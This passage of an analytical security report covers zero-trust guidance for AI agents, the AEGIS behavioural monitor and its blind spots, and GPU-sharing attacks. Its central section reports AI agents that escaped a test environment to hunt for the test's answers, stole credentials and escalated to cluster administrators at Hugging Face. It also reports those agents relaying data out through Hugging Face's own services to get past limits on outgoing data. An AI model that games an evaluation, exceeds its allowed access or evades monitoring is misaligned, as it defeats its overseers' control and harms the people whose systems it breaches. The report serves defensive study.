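The guide grades its recommendations in three tiers, and published accounts disagree about their names. Anthropic's announcement calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. The guide itself uses Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, in a sentence that Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) quotes, and IDSA's *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* gives the same three. "Advanced" is therefore the top tier in the guide and the middle one in the announcement, and a buyer should ask which a supplier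 means. Pomerium, which sells access-control software, summarises the tiers along these lines:

| | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic identity, short-lived tokens | Certificates and mutual TLS | Keys in security hardware, attestation |
| Permissions | By role, with everything else denied | By attributes, with temporary extra rights | A new decision for every action, with rights that end with the task |
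| Isolation | By identity | A sandbox for each agent | Confidential computing |
| Input and output | Format checks and pattern filters | Filters for known attacks and for meaning | Classifiers and human approval |

Anthropic expects each tier's measures to move down a tier as attacks improve. It already counts long-lived API keys as a gap at the lowest tier.

### Two critics of the guide

*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* judges the technical advice competent but criticises the guide for naming no authors and citing no sources. The guide's history jumps from Marsh's thesis in 1994 to NIST's publication in 2020, leaving out the Jericho Forum, Kindervag and Google. The guide also claims that all US federal agencies must adopt zero trust by 2027, although civilian agencies and the defence department have different targets and dates. These mistakes don't affect the recommended measures, but they are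 a reason to check the guide's other claims, and the lack of sources makes that harder.

*Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* argues that a design based on identity, sandboxes and lists of approved tools does not determine whether a particular action belongs to the current task. The article proposes a separate service that decides this and issues a short-lived grant for each operation, such as permission to run one set of tests for the next five minutes. A program outside the agent would check the grant before the operation runs. A sub-agent would receive its own narrower grant instead of inheriting its parent's.

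The article does not test its proposal, and the gap may be smaller than it suggests, because the guide's top tier already calls for a new authorisation decision at every action. Issuing grants by task also requires knowing what the task needs. A programmer can specify that in advance for an invoice with fixed steps. But when an agent is investigating an unfamiliar fault, neither the user nor the service may be able to identify the relevant files until the agent has looked.

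### AEGIS: watching what an agent does

Li and colleagues built AEGIS for research clusters that use Slurm, a widely used job scheduler. While an agent runs, a separate program checks signed evidence of its actions against the written limits of its task. The researchers call this behavioural attestation.

Every agent gets a profile of permitted behaviour with five kinds of limit. A profile for the hospital's agent might look like this, with invented values:

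| Kind of limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | Read the blood-pressure trial's folder and nothing else, up to 2 gigabytes |
| Network | Connect only to the model provider and send at most 1 megabyte an hour |
| Tools | Run the statistics program and the plotting program |
| Execution | Finish within four hours, on machine 14 |
| Data flow | Share no files with other agents |

A user can write the profile by hand, start from a template, or let a language model draft it from a description of the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in Slurm, so that an attacker can't substitute a looser one. It then works in a loop:

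1. A monitor on each machine uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel, to observe when the agent opens, reads or writes a file, starts a program, connects to an address or sends data.
2. Once a second, by default, the monitor signs a report of these actions and sends it to a central verifier.
3. The verifier compares the report with the profile. It also looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing a file that another reads soon afterwards, since two hijacked agents could each do half of a theft.
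4. If an agent has broken a limit, AEGIS responds through Slurm. It slows the job for a minor violation and withdraws access to shared files for a moderate one. It suspends the job for a severe violation, and for a critical one it ends the job and revokes its credentials.
5. The verifier records its decision in a log that reveals later tampering.

The monitor sits outside the agent, so an instruction that fools the model doesn't change what the kernel records. Disguising the instruction doesn't help the attacker either, because AEGIS checks the resulting action. If the hospital's agent opens a folder that isn't part of the trial, it breaks the limit regardless of what text led it to do so.

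Automatic responses are in tension with Anthropic's advice, as Pomerium reports it, that people should make containment decisions. Detection within a second helps little if someone then has to wake up and read an alert. Suspending a job automatically seems a reasonable compromise, because a person can resume it if the alarm was false.

### What the tests measured

Li and colleagues tested four kinds of attack, in which the harmful instructions or stolen data passed through shared storage, a temporary folder on a shared machine, a compromised tool, or several agents working together. On a single server with the working monitor and verifier, AEGIS caught each kind in all three of its trials. The median delay was about 0.5 seconds.

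That delay reflects the timing of the test, because Li and colleagues started each attack midway between two reports. Detection therefore took half a second when reports came every second, and 5 seconds when they came every 10. An attack that began just after a report would go unnoticed for almost the whole interval, and stopping the job takes further time. The median amount of data sent before detection was at most 519 bytes, but the test attacks carried very little data. At 100 megabits per second, an agent could send about 6 megabytes in half a second, or the notes of 1,250 patients at 5 kilobytes each.

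For a wider comparison, Li and colleagues replayed recorded attacks in a controlled program.

| Defence | Kinds of attack caught, out of four |
|---|---|
| AEGIS with all its checks | 4 |
| Strict sandboxing | 2 |
| Filtering of outgoing data | 2 |
| Auditing of file access | 2 |
| Analysis of each agent's habits | 0 |

AEGIS caught all four attacks only with an optional check, off by default, that searches for known wording in planted instructions. Without it, AEGIS missed the compromised tool in the controlled test. Li and colleagues themselves criticise rules based on known patterns, because an attacker can rephrase. Removing any one of three other special checks also let one attack through, and a profile that limited only file paths caught none. The checks match the attacks so closely that the test provides little evidence of how AEGIS would handle a fifth kind of attack.

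AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows totaling 42 actions. This is encouraging, but a system that wrongly flagged one action in a hundred would also get through 42 actions without an alarm about 66% of the time (0.99^42 ≈ 0.66). At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would set off about ten false alarms daily. Catching three attacks out of three is also weak evidence. If the trials were independent, a system that missed half of all attacks of one kind would still catch three in a row one time in eight.

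Li and colleagues wrote the attacks, the limits, the harmless tasks and the versions of the rival defences themselves. That is normal for a first study, and they separate the measurements on the working system from the controlled ones. But an outside team's attempts to evade the limits would provide much better evidence than more runs of the same four attacks.

The overhead looks acceptable. The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time at the default interval. Opening a file took 24% longer and reading one took 28% longer in tests that only opened or read files, which Li and colleagues treat as a worst case. In the controlled study, the total overhead was 1.1% with 10 agents and 4% with 500, and jobs that used files heavily slowed down more than those that mostly computed.

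### Someone has to write the limits

Li and colleagues say the main limitation is the quality of the profile. AEGIS treats anything the profile allows as legitimate. If the hospital's agent may send 1 megabyte an hour to its model provider, a hijacked agent can include 200 patients' notes in that traffic every hour without exceeding the limit. A lower limit would reduce the leak but might interrupt real work. A hijacked agent could also write a false conclusion into a report it is supposed to write, and a rule about files and addresses wouldn't detect it.

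Letting a language model draft the profile saves effort, but a mistake in the draft can grant a permission the task doesn't need. Li and colleagues recommend human review where security matters most. Review is manageable for a few standard jobs but much harder for thousands of short tasks with slightly different needs. It is hardest for agents that choose their own steps as they go, which are the ones people most want to use.

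Many of the limits in a profile, such as the permitted folders and addresses, are ordinary permissions that the operator could enforce with a sandbox or a firewall. That would block a forbidden action, whereas AEGIS detects it half a second later. AEGIS is most useful when no single action is wrong, as when the total of outgoing data keeps growing or a file passes between two agents.

AEGIS also monitors only what happens on the cluster's machines. If the agent asks a remote tool server to delete a record, the monitor detects only a connection to an approved address, so the tool server has to check the agent's token and scopes itself. AEGIS works only if no one has tampered with the kernel, monitor or scheduler. An attacker with full control of the machine, or a dishonest operator, could make the monitor report that the agent had done nothing unusual.

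## What breaches of AI platforms show about boundaries and credentials

Real intrusions are less controlled tests than the AEGIS trials, but nobody designs them to suit a particular defence. They may help show whether a boundary or a check on each request better contains an intruder who is already inside.

The best-documented intrusion into an AI platform took place at Hugging Face in July 2026. The intruders were OpenAI agents that had left a test environment and were looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were, and a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

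### From one worker to several clusters

Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to the longer account's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to trackr.live's step-by-step analysis, *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026). Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that most of the actions failed.

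The agents got in through software that processes the datasets customers upload. A malicious dataset let them read the keys and passwords in a worker's settings, and later run their own code on a worker. *Every credential was a read* (2026), by Delinea, which sells identity-security software, reconstructs what followed on 11 July. At 10:10 UTC the agents read the token that Kubernetes had given the worker. They also got the machine's own credentials from the cloud's metadata service, which gives a rented machine information about itself. With these credentials they obtained tokens for a storage program with far wider rights than the worker. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, they used these rights at 19:53 to take full control of a machine.

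Six minutes later, the agents opened an internal database with a password from the worker's settings. Between 20:23 and 21:32 they read the cluster's stored secrets, including a single object that held 136 keys. One key let new machines join the company's private network. Another belonged to a connector that served several clusters, and at 22:43 the agents used it to become administrators of two clusters within a second. They went on to reach most of the clusters that accepted it. This had taken about twelve and a half hours from when they read the worker's token, and less than three from when they took over the machine.

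The agents did much less damage than this access would have allowed. The only customer content Hugging Face found they had opened was five datasets, whose names suggest a link to the test's answers. They also read records of search queries. They read the internal database without changing it, and network logs show no bulk copying. They could write to some of the company's code repositories, but none of their changes reached a released product. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets, hosted apps or published software.

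Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation published in September, reports from public evidence that the agents also searched the company's Slack for information about their test. This is consistent with the company's count of customer datasets, but the agents evidently read more than customer data.

Hugging Face's monitoring tools connected the signs of the attack while it was under way, but did not rate the alert as serious enough to page the on-call team, which delayed the company's response. The attack ended after the security team cut the agents' network access. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI called on 20 July about stolen credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already revoked them.

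### Where access rested on implicit trust

Once the agents could run code on a worker, they rarely needed another software flaw. According to trackr.live, they used a valid credential or an existing permission at nearly every step. The table compares these credentials and permissions with the zero-trust rules they broke. Hugging Face announced some of the repairs in its first disclosure, and Delinea and noze describe the others in their accounts of the longer disclosure.

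| What the system allowed | Zero-trust rule it broke | Repair | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker acted on instructions hidden in a customer's dataset | Trust nothing inherently, including a registered user's data | Closed both flaws | Hugging Face |
| Any program on a machine could collect the machine's credentials from the metadata service | Identify the program, not the place where it runs | Blocked the metadata service for all containers | Delinea, noze |
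| A storage program could start containers anywhere in the cluster, with full access to the machine underneath | Grant the least privilege the task needs | Stricter rules on what a cluster will start | Hugging Face |
| One read returned 136 keys | Grant access to one resource at a time | Replaced the keys; moved more programs to workload identity | Delinea |
| A reusable key admitted any machine to the private network | Consider the requester's condition and circumstances | Replaced the network keys; promised tighter checks on where requests come from | Delinea |
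| One connector credential gave administrator rights on several clusters | Grant the least privilege, for one resource | Shut the connector down and began rebuilding it | Delinea |
| The key that signs identity tokens was stored with ordinary secrets | Protect each resource separately | Replaced the key | Delinea |

The obvious replacement for the connector would use a separate credential for each cluster. Delinea does not report that Hugging Face has chosen this.

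Hugging Face also replaced credentials on clusters the agents had never entered, and rebuilt a core cluster from scratch as a precaution. Delinea explains that such a wide clean-up made sense because, when systems share long-lived credentials, nobody can prove which systems an intruder did not reach. Narrow credentials would therefore have reduced the clean-up even if they had not prevented the intrusion.

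### Warnings from 2024

Two years earlier, in 2024, the cloud-security company Wiz had found similar weaknesses. It reported that a model uploaded to Hugging Face could run code on the machines that served it. From there, Wiz's researchers could use the metadata service to take on the machine's identity and potentially reach other customers' models. Wiz also found that customers of Replicate, another AI model host, shared a request queue, and that one customer's container could interfere with other customers' requests. Both companies fixed the flaws Wiz reported.

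The 2026 intrusion came through a different Hugging Face service, where containers could still reach the metadata service, a route Wiz had advised operators to block. A company can fix the service that a researcher tested and leave the same weakness in another.

In a separate incident in 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets stored on Spaces, its app-hosting service. It revoked some users' tokens and made fine-grained tokens the default, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform*. That change limited what a customer's stolen token could do, but the credentials that mattered most in 2026 belonged to the company's own machines.

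### What narrower credentials would have changed

The connector is the clearest case. If each cluster had accepted only its own credential, a stolen credential would have given access to one cluster instead of most of them. Similarly, if the storage program had been allowed only to manage disks, the agents could not have used it to start a container that controlled the whole machine.

The private network is a more awkward case for supporters of identity checks, because its supplier, Tailscale, sells it as a zero-trust network. According to Tailscale's own post-mortem (2026), the agents copied the reusable key to outside machines and enrolled 181 of them in the network. Each received a valid identity with all the access of a machine that runs Hugging Face's automated tests. Checking these identities on every connection would not have helped, because the network itself had issued them.

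Tailscale argues that this key did not need to exist. The cloud provider could have vouched for each test machine as it started, much as it vouches for a SPIRE node agent, leaving no stored key to copy. *Hugging Face Breach*, from Tailscale's competitor NetFoundry, objects that even a hardened Tailscale network depends on a secret that can admit new machines. Each company recommends something it sells, but both identify a reusable secret as the weakness.

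The access each credential gave mattered more than its lifetime. Shorter lifetimes alone would probably have made little difference. The storage program's tokens lasted 24 hours. If they had lasted one hour, the agents would have had to renew them about twice between taking over the machine and becoming administrators elsewhere, and they could have done so from that machine.

Some other measures also look more useful than they would have been. Trackr.live, which corrects an earlier version of its own reasoning on this point, examines several:

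- Restricting each token to one service would have done little, because the agents could request new tokens and name the service they wanted. With the stolen signing key, they could write a token for any service.
- Encrypting stored secrets protects a stolen disk. The agents asked the cluster for the secrets, and it decrypts them for anyone with permission to read them.
- Keeping the signing key in special hardware prevents copying. An intruder inside the program that uses the hardware can still ask it to sign false tokens.

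For the last problem, trackr.live recommends a separate signing service that, before signing a token, checks who it is for, what it gives access to and how long it lasts. This would limit misuse as well as theft. Replacing a stolen signing key also takes effect gradually, since each service may keep trusting the old key until it refreshes its list of trusted keys.

### What a stricter boundary would have changed

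A boundary would probably have helped most at the metadata service. Delinea considers blocking access to it the most effective single change in the sequence, and an operator can do this with a network rule that stops containers from connecting to one address. An intruder in the worker could then not have obtained the machine's identity by that route. This boundary protects a credential, so the result is hard to credit to only one of the two approaches.

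Hugging Face's main production database already had a strong boundary. It accepted connections only over a private link and from listed addresses, and the agents' two attempts to connect timed out. Delinea lists this among five controls that held, and classes four of them as authorisation decisions and one as an input filter. But an address list is a network rule, so a different count seems fairer:

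| Control that held | Type |
|---|---|
| Cloud permissions refused every attempt to change cloud resources | Permission |
| The credential store and cluster keys refused 84 operations | Permission |
| A policy on the build pipeline, the system that tests and publishes code, refused malicious changes | Permission |
| The production database was unreachable | Network |
| The dataset software refused to fetch data from unapproved addresses | Network |

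Both kinds of control worked in some places and failed in others. For example, the agents got around the address filter by making the software read local files.

Stronger isolation between clusters would have helped only if Hugging Face had also removed the routes between them, including the approved connector. Without the connector or the private network, the agents might have stayed in the cluster they first entered, but engineers would have had to manage each cluster separately. That might be too much work for a small company with a dozen clusters. Giving the connector a different credential for each cluster would preserve most of the convenience of managing them together.

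A platform that exists to publish customers' files cannot completely block outgoing data. noze reports that when the agents could not send data out directly, they relayed it through an app hosted on Hugging Face itself. They also received the results of their commands through the company's own interface and through datasets they had created. RAND's limits on outgoing data would not have protected the stolen keys either, because the keys were so small.

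Restricting where requests can come from looks more promising. The agents used Hugging Face's machine credentials from two outside hosting companies. A service that accepted those credentials only from Hugging Face's own machines would have refused these requests, although it would still accept requests from an intruder using a compromised internal machine. Such a restriction is compatible with zero trust, as are the NSA's narrower rights for remote workers.

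### What neither would have stopped

Neither approach would have kept the agents off the first worker. A dataset platform has to accept customers' data, and checking a customer's identity only confirms that the account may upload. Hugging Face could have limited the consequences by running each dataset in its own sandbox with no stored keys, though the agents would still have had whatever access the worker needed for its job.

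Both approaches can also generate refusals that nobody acts on. Delinea attributed only 271 of the recovered actions, about 1.5%, to the phases in which the agents moved through internal systems. A security team would have had to find these among thousands of failed attempts. Hugging Face says it has improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This may help as much as some of the credential repairs, since the agents did much of their work over a weekend.

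In the attempt on the build pipeline, the agents used a valid credential with write access to some repositories to propose a code change. Identity and network checks would both have accepted this. According to trackr.live, the attempt failed because a policy checked what was about to run, instead of accepting it because a known integration had proposed it. This protection is closer to limiting behaviour by task than to a boundary or an identity check.

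### The trouble with judging one case

It is easy to look back along the agents' route and conclude that closing any part of it would have stopped them. But they tried thousands of things that failed, and an agent that meets a closed route can try another. Suppose there were nine other possible routes, each with a 20% chance of being open, independently of the rest. After Hugging Face closed the route the agents took, the chance that at least one other remained open would be:

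1 − 0.8^9 ≈ 87%

If the company instead halved the chance for each of the nine routes, for example by narrowing every machine's credentials, the figure would fall to 1 − 0.9^9, or about 61%. These numbers are invented, and real routes often share weaknesses. Still, fixing one connector probably reduces risk less than the record of a single attack would suggest, and fixing a whole class of credentials probably reduces it more.

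The lack of damage is also limited evidence of the platform's security, because the agents wanted the answers to a test. A Hugging Face engineer told Forlini that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud in a mode that simulates the action without carrying it out. A control blocked them from the production database, but there is no comparable evidence that one protected the public models, which the agents may not have wanted to alter. A thief or saboteur with administrator rights on several clusters might have done far more harm.

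Published cases are a poor sample. Intrusions stopped at a gateway seldom produce detailed public reports, so there is little evidence of boundaries that worked, and undetected intrusions produce no reports at all. Hugging Face was unusually open about its mistakes, and other companies may have the same undisclosed faults. Much of the commentary also comes from companies with something to sell.

OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, concludes in its technical report that operators need least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication together, and should not assume that any one control is fully robust. The events at Hugging Face support this, but the advice does not cover which control an operator with a limited budget should improve first.

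### A test that could settle it

Researchers could compare the two approaches by building four copies of the same cluster, with the same jobs, data and initial flaw:

| | Wide credentials | Narrow credentials for each program |
|---|---|---|
| **Few internal boundaries** | Neither protection | Credentials alone |
| **Strict internal boundaries** | Boundaries alone | Both protections |

A comparison would run the same attacking agents on one worker in each copy of the cluster, with the same time and computing budget, and measure how many tenants' data the agents reached, how much they copied and how soon anyone noticed. It should also measure the delay and extra work for legitimate users, since an operator could contain any intruder by switching the cluster off.

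Testing each design once would prove little, because the agents might find a route by luck. Suppose one design contains the agents in 30% of runs and another in 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly 90 runs of each design. Using human attackers for that many runs would be very expensive, but AI agents can repeat an attack on rebuilt clusters.

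Mitiga's *Hugging Face Agentic Attack* describes a much narrower exercise, in which the company modelled the attack against its own platform and scored the result itself. OpenAI recommends that organisations continuously test their defences with their own attacking agents. If companies ran such agents on matched clusters and published the failures, operators would have much better evidence. Separate teams with equal time and money should configure the boundaries and the credentials, and the attackers should come from neither team. Otherwise, the results might only reflect a difference in skill between the teams.

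## Whether tenants can safely share a GPU

The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed credentials and network routes to move between machines. A tenant that shares a GPU with its target may need neither, because only the chip, the driver and the host's kernel separate two jobs on the same card. How well they separate the jobs depends on how the operator divides the card.

### Five ways to divide a card

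By default, an NVIDIA GPU runs each program for a short time and then switches to the next. Every program has its own page tables, which translate the addresses it uses into locations in GPU memory, so it normally cannot refer to another tenant's data. But tenants on the same card share the memory chips, caches and driver.

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs programs side by side. An operator can cap each program's share of the compute units. This makes performance more predictable but adds little security, because the programs still use the same memory chips and caches at the same time. A serious error in one program can also stop the others.

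A virtual GPU (vGPU) belongs to a virtual machine, which has its own kernel and its own copy of the driver. A manager program on the host passes each virtual machine's work to the physical GPU. This separates the software much better, but the virtual machines usually still take turns on the same compute units and caches.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature can divide one data-centre GPU into as many as seven hardware partitions. Each partition has its own compute units, part of the main cache, memory controllers and memory channels, according to *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026). Operators often assign these partitions to containers, which share the host's driver and kernel. On many cards, they can instead combine MIG with vGPU and assign each partition to a virtual machine.

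Giving each tenant a whole GPU provides the strongest separation. The tenants may still share the server's processor and the links between GPUs, and if they run in containers, they also share the driver and kernel.

| Way of sharing | GPU memory | Caches | Driver and kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | Same chips, separate page tables | Shared | Shared between containers |
| Side by side (MPS) | Same chips, separate page tables | Shared, at the same moment | Shared between containers |
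| Virtual GPU | A fixed share of the same chips | Usually shared | Separate, under one manager on the host |
| MIG partition | Separate channels | Main cache divided, some smaller structures shared | Shared between containers, separate with vGPU |
| Whole GPU | Separate | Separate | Shared between containers, separate between virtual machines |

### Leftovers from the last program

The simplest way for isolation to fail is for one program to read data that the previous one left in the GPU's memory. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, January 2024) showed that some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear the small, fast scratch memory in each compute unit between programs. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, an attacker could collect about 5.5 megabytes each time the victim used the GPU. Over one query to a model with 7 billion parameters, this added up to about 181 megabytes,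 which was enough to reconstruct the model's reply.

NVIDIA's cards did not have the flaw, and the affected manufacturers issued or promised fixes. The remedy is to clear the scratch memory before another program starts. Wiping a whole GPU between tenants applies the same principle on a larger scale.

### Escaping through the container software

Dividing a GPU between tenants does not protect them if one tenant takes over the host. In July 2025 Wiz reported a flaw that made this possible in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that makes GPUs available inside containers. Part of the toolkit runs with full privileges on the host while a container starts, and it accepted settings from the tenant's container image. A malicious image could therefore make it run the tenant's code with those privileges. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity.

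NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. Operators who had not updated were exposed however they divided the GPU, because a container with a whole GPU relies on the same toolkit as one that shares a GPU by taking turns. Giving each tenant a separate virtual machine would have contained the damage, because the attacker would have taken over only that tenant's virtual machine.

The code that manages the partitions also has flaws. stack.watch's *NVIDIA Display Driver Linux MIG Init Memory Corruption DoS* (2026) describes one from May, in which NVIDIA's Linux driver could corrupt data or hang while rearranging MIG partitions. A local user with few privileges could exploit it to stop other people's work, but not to read their data. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24197* rates its severity at 6.5 and lists two affected release series, one with drivers before 535.309.01 and the other with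 drivers before 580.159.03. Operators can fix both flaws by updating their software.

### When a neighbour can change memory

GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program activates one row often and fast enough, charge leaks from the rows beside it and some of their bits flip. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. An attacker can use it to change bits in rows they have no permission to access.

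In 2025, a group at the University of Toronto developed GPUHammer, the first attack to flip bits in an NVIDIA card's memory. It targeted the GDDR6 memory of an RTX A6000, a workstation card that clouds also rent out. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack cut an AI model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. It did not let the attacker read a model.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can use the same weakness to read and write GPU memory. NVIDIA's driver keeps page tables in GPU memory, where they can end up next to a user's data. A flipped bit in a page table can make a program's address point to a different memory location. If that location holds another page table, the program can change its own address mappings and gain access to all of the card's memory.

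On an A6000 GPU that users shared by taking turns, researchers stole secret keys from a cryptography library and read a language model's weights. They also reduced models' accuracy from as high as 80% to zero by changing a single instruction in a mathematics library. This change is harder to notice than damaged weights because the model's own files stay intact.

The attack also gave Lin and colleagues full control of the host. They did this by corrupting certain data that NVIDIA's driver trusts and the GPU can write. The IOMMU was on but didn't stop the attack, because the GPU wrote only to memory that the IOMMU allowed it to use.

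### GPUThor and error correction

GPUHammer and GPUBreach both failed on cards with error-correcting code (ECC) switched on, which NVIDIA recommended as the main defence. With ECC, the card stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, so it can repair one flipped bit in that group and detect two. ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and slows the card by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with ECC off by default.

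In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a much more intense pattern of memory accesses that flips bits faster than this error-correcting code can handle.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000, ECC off | What the attacker gained | With ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, 2025 | 16 | A damaged model | Fails |
| GPUBreach, 2026 | 45 | All GPU memory, then the host | Fails |
| GPUThor, 2026 | 114,488 | Crashes, all GPU memory, then the host | Still works |

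Researchers tested four workstation cards: the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With error-correcting code (ECC) turned off, they found 387 groups of bits with two flips and two groups with three. ECC cannot repair two flips in the same group, and three can cause it to "correct" the data to a wrong value without reporting an error.

Lin and colleagues could test the GPUThor attack with error correction (ECC) on for only one of their four cards, the A6000. They rented the other three from a provider that did not offer the option to turn ECC on. For those three, the evidence is the pattern of bit flips with ECC off, and the A5000 accounts for 306 of the 387 double flips. The published tests therefore do not fully support The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026), which reports that the attack takes over the host on all four cards with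 ECC on.

On the A6000 with ECC on, a double flip crashed the card about once every 1.02 hours and killed every job on it. If an operator needs 0.3 hours to restart the machine, the share of time lost is:

0.3 / (1.02 + 0.3) ≈ 23%

That is about five and a half hours a day for every tenant on the card. The card also marked itself as defective within 18 hours, and a dishonest owner could use this to claim a free replacement.

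Taking over the host required about four days of preparation and then less than two minutes for the attack itself. One triple bit flip was suitable, and it worked with the IOMMU on. Of the 94 double flips, 26 were also suitable because the card keeps using corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before it stops, but attacks using them needed the IOMMU off. Lin and colleagues tested this on a machine with no other tenants, where they could predict how the driver would place data in memory. With ECC on, a stranger on a busy shared card would find it harder to take control, but not to cause a crash.

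OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), written for research-computing sites, summarises the advice NVIDIA updated in August. NVIDIA advises sites to combine ECC with the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review how tenants share GPUs, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance. It says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. That is true of the double-flip attack, but GPUBreach and the triple-flip attack both succeeded with an IOMMU in place.

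Monitoring also has gaps. The counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a triple bit flip may not register. The Next Web reports that the researchers advise against sharing a physical GPU between tenants who don't trust each other, and that no patch can fix cards already in use.

### Which memory has held up

Lin and colleagues also ran GPUThor on other cards and found no bit flips. These cards included the A30, which uses HBM2 stacked memory, the RTX 4090, which uses GDDR6X, and newer GDDR6 cards such as the L4 and L40. They found none even on the A10, a GDDR6 data-centre card from the same generation as the vulnerable four.

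The tests covered one gigabyte on each card. The A5000 had about 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, so a test of that size would have revealed the same weakness in another card. The result is weaker evidence about other access patterns. GPUThor depended on working out when the built-in protection on A-series cards acts, and someone may do the same for another card. According to Lin, Yan and colleagues, NVIDIA's notice suggests that GPUs from several generations may be vulnerable.

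Whether the takeover works on the A100, which companies used to train many of their models, is disputed. The Next Web, citing BleepingComputer, reports that it can still work and that NVIDIA has not said either way. According to *GPUThor*, an A100 can confine a detected error to the program it affects, which makes crashes less useful to an attacker. But a triple flip could still get through because the A100 relies on the same class of error correction.

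Nobody has published even a single bit flip on an A100, let alone a triple flip. The Toronto group looked for flips on an A100 in 2025 and found none. Other researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips on laboratory boards, so the memory type is not immune. If someone learned to flip bits on an A100, ECC would probably not protect it.

How far MIG would help is also untested. Lin, Yan and colleagues left out both MIG and vGPU because operators mainly use them on cards with HBM. MIG's separate memory channels should stop a tenant from flipping bits in a neighbour's partition, but they might not protect the host, because the attack on the host starts with the tenant's own page tables.

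### Patterns that cross virtual machines and partitions

A tenant who can't read a neighbour's memory may still learn what the neighbour is doing through a side channel. Two programs that use the same part of a chip slow each other down, and a spy can detect this by measuring how long its own work takes. Two cooperating programs can also use these delays as a covert channel, where one sends the other a message by slowing it down on purpose.

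Virtual GPUs leak in this way through the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache of recent address translations. In 2026, Jin, Guo and Zhang used this leak to identify the web pages that people on neighbouring virtual desktops were visiting, and to find hidden opponents in the game Counter-Strike 2. The attacks worked even though each victim had its own virtual machine, kernel and driver.

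MIG divides the main cache, and Gu and colleagues confirmed that one partition can't push another's data out of it. But researchers keep finding parts of the GPU that MIG leaves shared. In 2023 a team showed that partitions on NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs share the last level of the TLB. In *Veiled Pathways* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues built channels between partitions using parts outside the compute cores, including one channel that relies on changes in the memory's clock frequency.

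Gu and colleagues found a leak in the divided cache itself on an H100. A memory barrier is an instruction that makes earlier memory operations finish before later ones start. A barrier in one partition slows one kind of read in every partition. The GPU issues barriers whenever a program launches a new piece of work, so a spy who times those reads can track when a neighbour launches work. The pattern of launches differs between language models, and the spy could use it to identify the model and estimate the number of input and output tokens.

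This matters for confidential computing too, because NVIDIA describes MIG in its documentation as the way to fit several protected environments on one GPU. When Gu and colleagues ran their tests, NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that combined MIG with confidential computing.

### PAGE404: counters that MIG does not divide

The newest of these leaks is in the GH200, a module that joins an Arm processor to a Hopper GPU. The GPU can read the processor's memory directly, which is useful when a model's data doesn't fit in the GPU's own memory. Hardware counters track which parts of the processor's memory the GPU reads most. By default, after 256 reads of one part, the driver moves that data into the GPU's memory, where access is faster.

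Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found in *PAGE404* that the GPU has only 256 of these counters, in eight sets of 32, and that all MIG partitions share them. When one tenant's program needs a counter, it may displace another tenant's. The second tenant's count then restarts, so its data moves late, and that tenant can detect the delay by timing its own reads.

As a covert channel, this carried about 8,500 bits a second between partitions, with an error rate of 1.5%. Using two sets of counters raised the speed to 15,500 bits a second and the error rate to about 5%. At the lower speed, a compromised job in the hospital's partition could pass a 5-kilobyte patient note to a neighbour in about five seconds, without sending anything over the network. Passing the notes of 100,000 patients would take more than five days, and a 140-gigabyte model would take more than four years. The channel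 therefore endangers keys and selected records but poses little risk to model weights.

A second leak comes from the driver, which all the containers share. It handles requests to move data one after another, so a neighbour's activity delays them. Cooperating programs could send about 8,100 bits a second in this way, though the message got through in only about half of the runs. As a side channel the delays revealed more:

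| What the spy tried to learn | Possibilities | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which language model a neighbour was running | 20 | About 94% correct |
| The same, after training on one provider's machine and testing on another's | 20 | 72% correct |
| Which other GPU program a neighbour was running | 25 | About 94% correct |
| Which ordinary program a neighbour was running on the processor | 25 | Up to 89% correct |
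| How many tokens a model had processed | 20 prompts | Wrong by 4.6 tokens on average |

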